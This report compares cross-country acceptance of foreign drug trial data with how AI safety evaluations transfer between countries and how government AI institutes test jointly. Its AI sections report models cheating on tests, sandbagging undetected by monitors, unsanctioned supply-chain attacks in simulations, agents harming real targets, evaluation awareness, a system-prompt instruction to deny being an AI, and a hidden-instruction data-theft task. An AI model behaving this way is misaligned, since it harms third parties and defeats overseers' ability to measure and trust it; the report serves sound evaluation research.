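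China has moved its written standards for running trials closer to those of other countries. The revised rules, which took effect on 1 September 2026, follow the latest ICH standard and add a chapter on data governance, according to Mondaq's *China Revises Good Clinical Practice Rules*. They could resolve disagreements over what hospitals should do, but they don't give the FDA access to check what hospitals did. Foreign privacy laws can also restrict that access. If the FDA can't get access, Foley Hoag suggests that companies ask it for a waiver and agree on another way to validate the data.

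### Local patients in East Asia

East Asian regulators more often ask directly for data from local patients. The table combines the current guidance described by Skerritt and colleagues with Taiwan's drug-by-drug review under E5.

| Regulator | What can lead to a demand for local data | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Doubt that results apply to American patients or practice, or that the data are valid | Flexible application of the rules, and waivers that serve public health |
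| Japan | Doubt about safety in Japanese people, or too few Japanese patients to judge consistency | Serious or rare diseases, children's medicines, and drugs whose safety seems acceptable |
| China | A drug already tested abroad but not in Chinese patients | Conditional approval for life-threatening diseases if the drug is better than existing ones |
| Taiwan | Doubt about the drug's sensitivity to ethnic factors | A waiver of the bridging study |
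| South Korea | The regulator's advice on a particular trial | The written rules usually set no number of patients, so the demand can vary |

In December 2023, Japan relaxed its position on early studies. Under new guidance, companies can skip the usual phase I study in Japanese volunteers for drugs that meet a serious unmet need, including drugs for rare diseases and for children. They can also skip it for other drugs if the safety of Japanese participants is judged "clinically acceptable".

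The first exception exists because Japanese patients with rare diseases lose more by waiting. Drugs for these diseases are no less likely than others to reach higher blood levels in Japanese patients. The second exception depends on the kind of judgement that companies and the regulator have disagreed about in the past. The refusals that companies reported came before the new guidance, so they don't show how strictly the regulator applies it.

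The regulator also approves some medicines without any trial in the Japanese patients who will take them. Haigo and colleagues broke down the 171 children's products in their study by where the trials in children took place:

| Trials in children | Products |
|---|---|
| Japan only | 31 |
| Separate trials in Japan and abroad | 36 |
| Multinational trials that included Japan | 46 |
| Abroad only | 25 |
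| None | 33 |

For 58 products, about a third, no Japanese child took part in a trial that supported the approval. Some of these drugs were already approved for Japanese adults, so the regulator often had other local evidence. But the 25 products with trials only abroad show that the regulator doesn't always require Japanese children to take part.

Japan comes closest to relying on another regulator's decision when a company wants a new use for a drug already approved in Japan. Its regulator can approve the new use without some or all of the usual Japanese trials if foreign approval, experience with the drug or published research provides a scientific basis. Japan can also grant early approval to a drug available in the United States or the European Union when it urgently needs the drug to stop a dangerous disease from spreading.

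But another country's decision doesn't always persuade a regulator. The company that makes baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug, sought approval in Japan to treat children with COVID-19. It cited an American emergency authorisation but submitted no data from children, and Japan approved the drug only for adults.

China is less strict in practice than Skerritt and colleagues' summary implies, which says that the country requires a bridging study for drugs already proven abroad. Of the foreign drugs in Tang and Yang's count, China approved far more without any domestic trial than on the basis of a bridging study. China's drug review centre has also published guidance on using multiregional trials to weigh a drug's benefits and risks, which Skerritt and colleagues see as bringing the country closer to international standards. A company planning to sell a drug in China would learn more from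 recent decisions on similar drugs than from the general rule.

Taiwan published bridging guidance in 2023 that Skerritt and colleagues describe as similar to China's, but Taiwan has waived most bridging studies in the past. South Korea's unwritten targets may be the hardest to plan for, because a company learns its target only by asking. Outsiders also can't compare the targets for different drugs.

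### Science and industrial policy

The FDA asks for enough Americans in each cancer trial. This is close to the country-specific demands that Skerritt and colleagues think science alone rarely justifies. The FDA accepts that foreign participants can share the ancestries of American patients, but says ancestry can be hard to characterise.

American medical practice is a better reason for the request, because the treatment cancer patients get before and after a trial can differ between countries. Chinese sites, for example, can enrol patients two to three times faster than American ones, according to the FDA figures in *The Race For Clinical Trials*, partly because more of their patients haven't yet had treatment. The speed attracts companies to China, but having more untreated patients makes it less certain that the results apply to Americans who have already tried several drugs.

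"This is not protectionism," the four FDA officials write in a passage quoted by BioSpace, adding that many foreign institutions produce excellent data. Their main demand is that foreign trials follow good clinical practice, and the FDA holds American trials to the same standard, which supports their denial.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the reliability of foreign data is not the only concern. One of the editorial's three concerns, that Americans miss out on new treatments during trials, has nothing to do with reliability. A senior FDA representative told BioSpace that the agency wants a "level playing field", so that companies can't gain by cutting corners abroad. The agency is also trying to bring early research back to the United States through Operation TrialBlazer, a government programme that aims to shorten the time before a drug's first trial in people.

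Some proposals would favour American trials regardless of the quality of foreign ones. BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*, an opinion article by a physician who has led clinical trials, describes a proposal to halve the new-drug application fee for drugs with an early trial based in the United States, saving the company about $2.3 million. Members of the House of Representatives have also suggested banning the use of data from China in applications to begin trials in the United States.

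In August 2026, after reports of three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site. That would reverse the current rule, under which the FDA inspects a site if it thinks an inspection is necessary. Because inspectors can visit only a fraction of sites, the FDA would have to reject many sound trials.

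The FDA may also have helped push research abroad. Charlie Paterson, a consultant quoted by Applied Clinical Trials, says staff losses at the agency in 2025 led to more cautious advice and more orders to halt trials, so companies turned to other regulators for guidance. If he is right, faster and clearer advice from the FDA would bring some trials back without new restrictions on foreign data.

Asking what would satisfy the regulator helps separate scientific from industrial motives. If a company can meet the regulator's concern with better records or a comparison with the right treatment, the demand has a scientific purpose. If the regulator will accept only a local trial, however good the foreign evidence, it should explain what local patients would add. A fee discount openly serves an industrial purpose, and governments can defend it on those grounds without casting doubt on foreign data.

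### Delayed and missing drugs

Skerritt and colleagues argue that local requirements delay new drugs in East Asia, but they don't estimate by how much. In Tang and Yang's data, 82 of the 279 foreign drugs that China approved (29%) relied on a bridging study or additional trials in China, which gives a rough upper limit on the share that separate local trials could have delayed. Some of the other 71% may have waited for Chinese patients to join an international trial.

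Even when a drug needs a local trial, the regulator may not be responsible for the whole delay. Suppose a drug reaches patients in one country 48 months after its American approval. The company took 24 months to decide whether the market was worth entering, the bridging study took 18, and the application took 6. Abolishing the bridging requirement would have saved at most 18 months. Even with the requirement in place, the company might have saved nearly all of those 18 months by including local patients in its original trials.

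Drugs that never arrive are harder to count and to explain. If a company expects to earn $8 million in a country before paying for a $10 million local trial, it will stay away. Waiving the trial could have changed that decision, but so could a larger market or a higher price. Researchers therefore can't simply divide the missing drugs into those lost to regulation and those lost for commercial reasons.

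Smaller companies are especially likely to face this choice. Skerritt and colleagues note that these companies have brought a growing share of new drugs to regulators over the past decade, and that the cost of extra trials can make it not worth seeking approval in some countries. A requirement for local trials could keep a small company out of a country while barely affecting a large one that already has hospitals signed up in Tokyo and Seoul.

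Children's medicines in Japan show how much other causes matter. Haigo and colleagues report that 60–70% of medicines for children there are used outside their approved terms, mainly because companies have been slow to develop medicines for children. Children are a small market, they need different formulations as they grow, and parents have to cooperate with trials. The United States and the European Union require companies to plan studies in children while still developing the drug for adults. Japan has introduced a similar but voluntary process.

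The Japanese regulator approved many of these products with little or no local data from children, so its demands for local trials probably aren't the main reason that others are missing. But the study covers only products that companies submitted, so it can't show how many companies expected a demand for a local trial and decided not to apply.

### Approval before the doubts are settled

A regulator that has some doubts about foreign data can approve a drug conditionally instead of refusing it or requiring another trial first. Japan does this for serious diseases with no effective treatment and so few patients that a local trial would be difficult or slow. The company must provide some evidence of benefit and safety before approval, then confirm both with studies after the drug goes on sale.

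The Japanese regulator can also require the company to monitor every patient who takes the drug, as it did for about a quarter of the children's products. It often does this when there is little trial data or when it suspects a serious side effect. Monitoring reveals less when fewer people take the drug. With 300 new patients a year, the company would need about ten years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

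Monitoring also lacks a control group, because everyone monitored takes the drug. It works best for harms that are rare without the drug and appear soon after treatment starts, such as the skin reactions to carbamazepine. It is a poor way to find out whether a drug prolongs survival less in Japan than abroad.

The FDA has considered similar follow-up, issuing draft guidance in August 2023 on studying underrepresented groups after approval. Friends of Cancer Research asked it to explain when companies could use such studies to make up for gaps in an international cancer trial. A company has less reason to finish a study quickly once its drug is on sale, so the regulator should set a deadline and decide in advance which results would lead it to change or withdraw the approval.

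A regulator can also approve the drug for fewer people. The FDA warns that it may limit a cancer drug's approved use to patients like those in the trial if most of them came from regions where the disease has different causes. Skerritt and colleagues cite a study that found narrower approved uses for cancer drugs in Japan than in the United States. Japan also limited one use of alemtuzumab, a drug given before a stem-cell transplant, to adults because no studies had tested the proposed dose in Japanese children.

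Such a limit matches the approval to the evidence, but other patients may still get the drug. Doctors in Japan already give children many medicines outside their approved terms. If a child has no good alternative, a doctor may prescribe a drug approved only for adults and have to work out the dose without the regulator's advice.

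## What can make an AI evaluation come out differently in another country

Identical copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine its answers. But the product a company builds around those weights can differ between countries, so a government that doubts a foreign evaluation has to examine the product as well as the people who use it.

ICH's division of factors into intrinsic and extrinsic only partly fits AI. The model version is the closest thing to an intrinsic factor. Nearly everything else would count as extrinsic, including the company's filters and tools, the users' language and requests, the computer networks around them, and the evaluators' methods. Unlike a patient's genes, the model version is the company's choice, and testers abroad can use the same one.

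Some doubts about whether a safety result applies in another country are easier to resolve for an AI model than for a drug. Testers in London can run a model with the filters and language that people in Nairobi will use, if the company supplies the settings and someone on the team reads Swahili.

Even an exact repeat of an evaluation can give a different result, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 20%, another country repeating the ten attempts would have an 11% chance of seeing no successes and a 12% chance of four or more.

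### Model versions and safeguards

Two governments can test different products under the same model name. To protect its models against misuse in cyberattacks, OpenAI trains them to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous activity), and looks for abuse afterwards. Evaluators often ask for some of these safeguards to be turned off so they can measure what the model itself can do.

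AISI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, to find out whether the model would attack targets outside a cybersecurity test it was given. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the whole environment was simulated and the cyber classifiers were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

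The 29.2% is the rate with the classifiers off, not an estimate of how often the public version would do this. OpenAI designed the classifiers to block such behaviour, so the rate with them on could be much lower, but nobody can calculate it from the 29.2%. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a similar warning about a later set of tests.

Results from tests without safeguards are still useful to a government worried about criminals who get around the safeguards. A government that wants to know what ordinary users can obtain needs a test with the safeguards the company will use in that government's country.

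Safeguards can also vary between users of one model. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from people flagged as potentially high risk. If the company flagged a larger share of users in one country, the same model would refuse requests more often there.

Businesses that build products on a model can also change its behaviour, usually through a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. AISI's *RealityTest* measures how often AI systems disclose that they are AI when people try to find out. Anthropic's Claude Opus did so in close to 90% of cases, but the rate fell below 5% when researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt. Across all the models tested, the same sentence reduced disclosure to between 3% and 27%.

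The model version also mattered. GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1, a later model from the same company, in 86%. A government relying on a foreign test of disclosure would need to know the version and what local businesses may put in the system prompt.

### Tools and surrounding software

Evaluators connect a model to a test through a harness, software that gives the model each task and carries out its actions. The harness also determines what memory and tools the model can use.

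ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort.

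| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The worst score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above the best with the Standard harness. In trial terms, the harness is an effect modifier because it changes how much reasoning effort matters. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, because Astra already solves nearly everything at low effort.

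Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its maker's own features. The two scores are easy to confuse. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW admits that it and others had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the harness mattered for Sol.

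A limit on computing can have a similar effect. Evaluators usually cap how much computing an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may use. AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A national institute with a small budget could therefore report a lower capability than a richer one testing the same model.

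These differences come from the testing setup rather than the country. Two laboratories in the same city could disagree just as much if they used different harnesses. When national results conflict, a government should compare the software and budgets before looking for a local explanation.

### The evaluator's own methods

Scoring can change a result even more than the harness. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

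| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success measures the model's ability to exploit flaws in a test. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes much of the evidence on long tasks.

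The result also depends on whether evaluators notice the cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in a July 2026 study attempted to cheat at least sometimes. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or prohibited action that serves the task's goal. Evaluators can't rely on asking the models afterwards, because the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, and an institute without that access might miss cases of cheating and report a longer time horizon.

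Two reasonable tests can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Astra in that test but better than Astra in AISI's simulations.

| Tester | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
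| AISI | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The testers used different scenarios and counted different behaviour, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a good result for its new model. But AISI's scenario may have raised Astra's rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval. The older models never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say clearly that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so the reply can't be the whole explanation unless Astra also treated it as permission to ignore the clearer instructions.

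In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues studied such details systematically. They randomly switched on or off 12 features of a test environment, such as human oversight or a conflict between the model's goals and its operators'. The study covered 11 environments, 23 models and more than 600,000 runs, according to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* A goal conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Telling a model not to do anything that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

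An evaluator's mistakes can affect the result too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

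The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The calculation that 300 requests give a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs in 1% of requests assumes the requests are independent, so it can fail when agents influence each other. If another country repeated the test with isolated agents, it might see much less of this behaviour, or none.

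AISI has since changed its own testing conditions. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. If a later model attacks fewer outside targets, it may be better behaved, or it may have had fewer opportunities.

### Language

Language is the most obvious reason a safety result might not hold in another country. According to *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, developers and researchers test the safety of leading models almost exclusively in English. A model that learned mainly from English examples to refuse dangerous requests may not recognise the same requests in Hausa.

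Recent studies disagree about the size of the problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap depended on the type of harm. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them, and strongest against intellectual property violations. But *LSR* describes the loss of refusals in West African languages as severe enough to be a real safety gap in practice.

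Evaluations of the same model in two countries could give different results and both be right, since a model has usually seen far more text in some languages than in others. A government whose people speak a language with little text online should therefore give little weight to a model's average score across many languages.

It is unclear whether newer models have narrowed the gap in safeguards between languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, cites older studies that found weaker safeguards in languages with little training text. But studies differ in their languages, requests and models, so a smaller gap in a later study isn't evidence of progress. To find out, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same requests in the same languages.

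Translating test requests can create a false difference between a model's results in two languages, or hide a real one. A literal translation of an English request may be something no local speaker would write. *LSR* uses matched requests in English and the local language, and also requests written in the local language with local framing. Matched requests make it easier to isolate the effect of language, while requests by native speakers better represent what users will ask the model.

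A lower refusal rate also doesn't always mean more harm, because a model with poor Somali may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with useless text. Evaluators need to record whether the model refused and whether any answer it gave would have helped.

Because reading thousands of answers is slow, researchers often use another AI model as an automated grader, and graders may also be worse in some languages. Let *s* be the share of harmful answers that a grader catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

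measured rate = *s* × (true rate) + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 10% of a model's English answers are harmful, and the grader catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The measured rate is 11.3%. In the local language, 20% of answers are harmful, but the grader catches only half of them. It still wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so the measured rate is 11.6%. The two measured rates are almost the same, even though the model gives harmful answers twice as often in the local language.

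Native speakers can correct this by grading a random sample themselves. If they find that *s* is 50% and *f* is 2%, the true rate is (11.6 − 2) ÷ (50 − 2), or 20%. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* calculates its rates from human judgements and concludes that human oversight is still necessary, especially for subtle harms.

*SomaliBench Eval* uses an automated grader, checked by a native speaker among its authors. It reports how often the two agreed and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if a grader and a speaker each label 90% of answers as refusals, chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of answers. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

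AI testers can get large samples more easily than drug companies can. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests in English and 10% in another language, testers need about 435 requests in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the requests takes little time, though finding enough native speakers to check the answers may take longer.

### Users and lawful uses

People who speak the same language can still use a model differently. For *RealityTest*, AISI asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. They typed or spoke 3,152 questions in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe.

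AISI found that the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 10–18% for the choice of model. It also found that machine-written questions, which many earlier tests used, varied much less than those people wrote.

These figures show that wording matters, but not that people in different countries word their questions differently. If they do, a government can adjust for it with the same weighted sum that works for metaboliser types. Suppose a model discloses that it is an AI in response to 90% of direct questions and 40% of indirect ones. In a country where 30% of people ask directly, the overall rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%. The rate is 70% in a country where 60% ask directly. To make this adjustment, the government needs a survey of how its own people ask and the foreign results broken down by type of question.

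Local law can change what counts as a good answer. Growing a few cannabis plants at home is legal in most of Canada and illegal in Japan. If a model explains how to do it, a Canadian evaluator might record a helpful answer and a Japanese evaluator a safety failure. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the Japanese evaluator could rescore the original answers instead of running a new test, provided the answers were shared and not only the Canadian scores.

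The European Union and California have rules on when an AI system must disclose that it is an AI. A model that does so in 86% of cases might be acceptable in a place without such rules but fall short in one that has them.

### Local networks and defences

A test can accurately measure a model's ability to attack a computer network and still be a poor guide to the damage the model would do in a particular country. AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

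The simulated network differed from most real ones. It had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. All the computers were on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended.

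Some of these features made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Others may have made it harder, because real networks often contain old and forgotten systems. A country with many unpatched computers could be more vulnerable than the test suggests, and one whose organisations watch their networks closely could be safer. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

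Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attacks when no security team is watching. If security teams in one country stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the success rate there falls to 8%. If teams in another country stop only 30%, it falls to 56%. Both governments can accept the 80% as a measure of the model's ability, but each needs its own estimate of how well its defences work.

The benefits of a model depend on local institutions too. The UK government piloted the use of AI models to find security flaws in government software, and found that staff still had to decide which findings mattered and get the flaws fixed. A country with fewer people to do this work would gain less from the same model.

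### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices signs of a test, the result will be too reassuring. AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulations, because Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were simulated. The result could also be too alarming, since a model might attack more freely if it treats the targets as fictional. AISI's incident report does not establish how far the agents that attacked real targets treated the situation as fictional.

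A test environment can reveal specific details about who runs it. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide its own involvement. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Repeating a test in another country doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of an evaluator's tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of them. The chance of seeing at least one case in 300 tests is then 45%, compared with over 99% if the model recognised none. Another 300 similar tests in a second country would raise the combined chance to 70%, but both countries would still, on average, estimate the rate at about a tenth of its true value, so agreement between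 their results wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate.

Improving a test helps more than adding a second one. Souly et al. (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios and found that none of the models they tested could reliably tell the resulting records from those of real use. This is encouraging, but a more capable model might find clues that these models missed, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new model.

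A low score on a capability test can also be misleading, because the model may have held back. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra sometimes underperformed on safety research tasks without making this apparent, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A model may hold back because it recognises a test or for some other reason. In either case, both the government that ran the test and a foreign government that accepted the score would underestimate what the model can do.

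### Which results are likely to carry over

ICH lists properties that make a drug more or less sensitive to ethnic factors, and a similar ranking is possible for AI evaluations. The ranking below is an inference from the evidence on each factor, not the result of a study that ran all three types of evaluation in several countries.

| Type of evaluation | Likely sensitivity to the country | Main reasons |
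|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software | Low | The tasks are much the same everywhere, and testers can use identical weights |
| Safeguards against misuse and harmful content | Higher | Languages, filters and laws differ |
| Effects on users and institutions | Highest | Habits, defences and public services differ, and a simulation may not reproduce them |

The low rating for dangerous capabilities applies only when the model version, harness, computing budget and scoring rule are the same. METR's and ARC Prize's results show that differences in these can change a score greatly. But a second government can copy all of them, which it can't do with another country's users.

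Some evaluations are more or less sensitive to country than their category suggests. Persuasion is a dangerous capability, but how well a model persuades people probably depends on their language and existing beliefs, so a test in one country may carry over poorly to another. A filter that blocks malicious computer code is a safeguard, but it may work almost equally well everywhere because programmers in different countries use the same programming languages.

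## How governments test AI together and use each other's results

The nearest AI equivalent to a multiregional trial is a series of joint tests by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI, 2026). Its members are public testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became the network's coordinator when the name changed.

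The network has published three joint exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each member's role in these exercises and found no later exercise as of October 2026.

| | Pilot | Ten-language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | General abilities | Safeguards against harmful requests | Fraud, data leaks and hacking |
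| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Size | Three existing benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking puzzles |
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

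### What the institutes tested

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* states that the pilot's aim was to learn how to run a test jointly. The three institutes chose a model that anyone can download and gave it mathematics problems, reading questions and a multilingual knowledge test. They knew that models probably already scored near the maximum on two of the benchmarks. According to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, the teams met weekly and recorded how they prompted the model and how much randomness they allowed in its answers.

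In the ten-language exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, their full report, covers English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. On average, one of the two models gave an acceptable answer 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The UK led a separate cybersecurity strand.

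In the next exercise, the institutes tested two agents by giving them simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting a list of messages that included a password. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%.

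For the hacking puzzles, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on a common set-up with ten attempts at each puzzle. Each institute then changed different settings, such as the computing limit or the available tools. The United States didn't take part in the agent exercise, but the three institutes used an American implementation of one set of puzzles.

### One laboratory and many graders

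The ten-language exercise worked mostly like a multiregional trial with a central laboratory. Singapore ran both models in every language and sent the answers to the other institutes, whose native speakers graded them. A third model also graded the answers.

The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. The rate was between 5% and 10% for Farsi, French and Korean, and at most 5% for the other four languages.

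The automated grader was worse at finding harmful answers than these percentages suggest. In the breakdown Japan's institute published for 400 prompts, human graders found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the automated grader caught 41 of them. It never flagged an acceptable answer, so it agreed with people on 90% of the answers despite missing about half of the harmful ones. For the other model, it caught only 11 of 30 harmful answers but agreed with people 95% of the time. A government that accepted only the automated scores would have put the first model's rate of harmful answers at 10% instead of 20%.

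The human graders could see which model had produced each answer and what the automated grader had decided. That may have drawn them towards agreement, and Japan's institute recommended hiding this information in future. For the agent exercise, the institutes moved the automated grades to a separate sheet.

Disagreement was higher in the agent exercise, at 15–36% for one automated grader and 23–41% for another. Agents' behaviour is probably harder to judge than a single answer, but the models and tasks had also changed, and human graders were less exposed to the automated grade. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

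The two automated graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 40% in both Mandarin and Hindi. If a grader subtracts 10 points in Mandarin and adds 10 in Hindi, the agent will score 30% in Mandarin and 50% in Hindi, a 20-point difference caused entirely by the grader.

Human graders working in different languages can also judge similar answers differently. In one case, the English and French answers were similar, but the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to help a wrongdoer and the English grader didn't. The institutes attributed over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but many languages had few graders, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each. The Korean institute used four reviewers, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds.

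In some tests, models rarely answered in the language of the prompt. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. When prompted in Cantonese, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. The Cantonese results still show what a Cantonese speaker would receive, but they provide little evidence about the safety of answers written in Cantonese.

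Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers. The prompts were in Hong Kong Cantonese, but the grader applied the laws and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested a violation, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. E5 has a similar weakness when a company studies volunteers who have the right ancestry but live abroad.

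### Repeating the test elsewhere

Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, using the same prompts and settings as Singapore but slightly different computing set-ups. This part of the exercise comes closest to showing what a government needs to know before relying on a foreign laboratory, because the language and model stay the same while the tester changes.

Such a comparison needs care because the results for Japanese differ. Japan's institute reported that 63.7% of jailbreak attempts in Japanese succeeded against one model, so about 36% of the answers were acceptable. In the main analysis, around 50% of answers in this category were acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The difference could come from the computing set-up, the grading, or the use of one rounded figure for three languages. Researchers would need to compare the two laboratories'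 answers prompt by prompt to find the cause.

The hacking puzzles provide better evidence about which settings matter. Changing the agents' instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect on success in the main statistical analysis. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, reduced one model's success but not the other's. On one set of puzzles, that model's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Yet Korea varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant effect on safety. Two governments should therefore match such settings even if one has found that a setting made no difference in another test.

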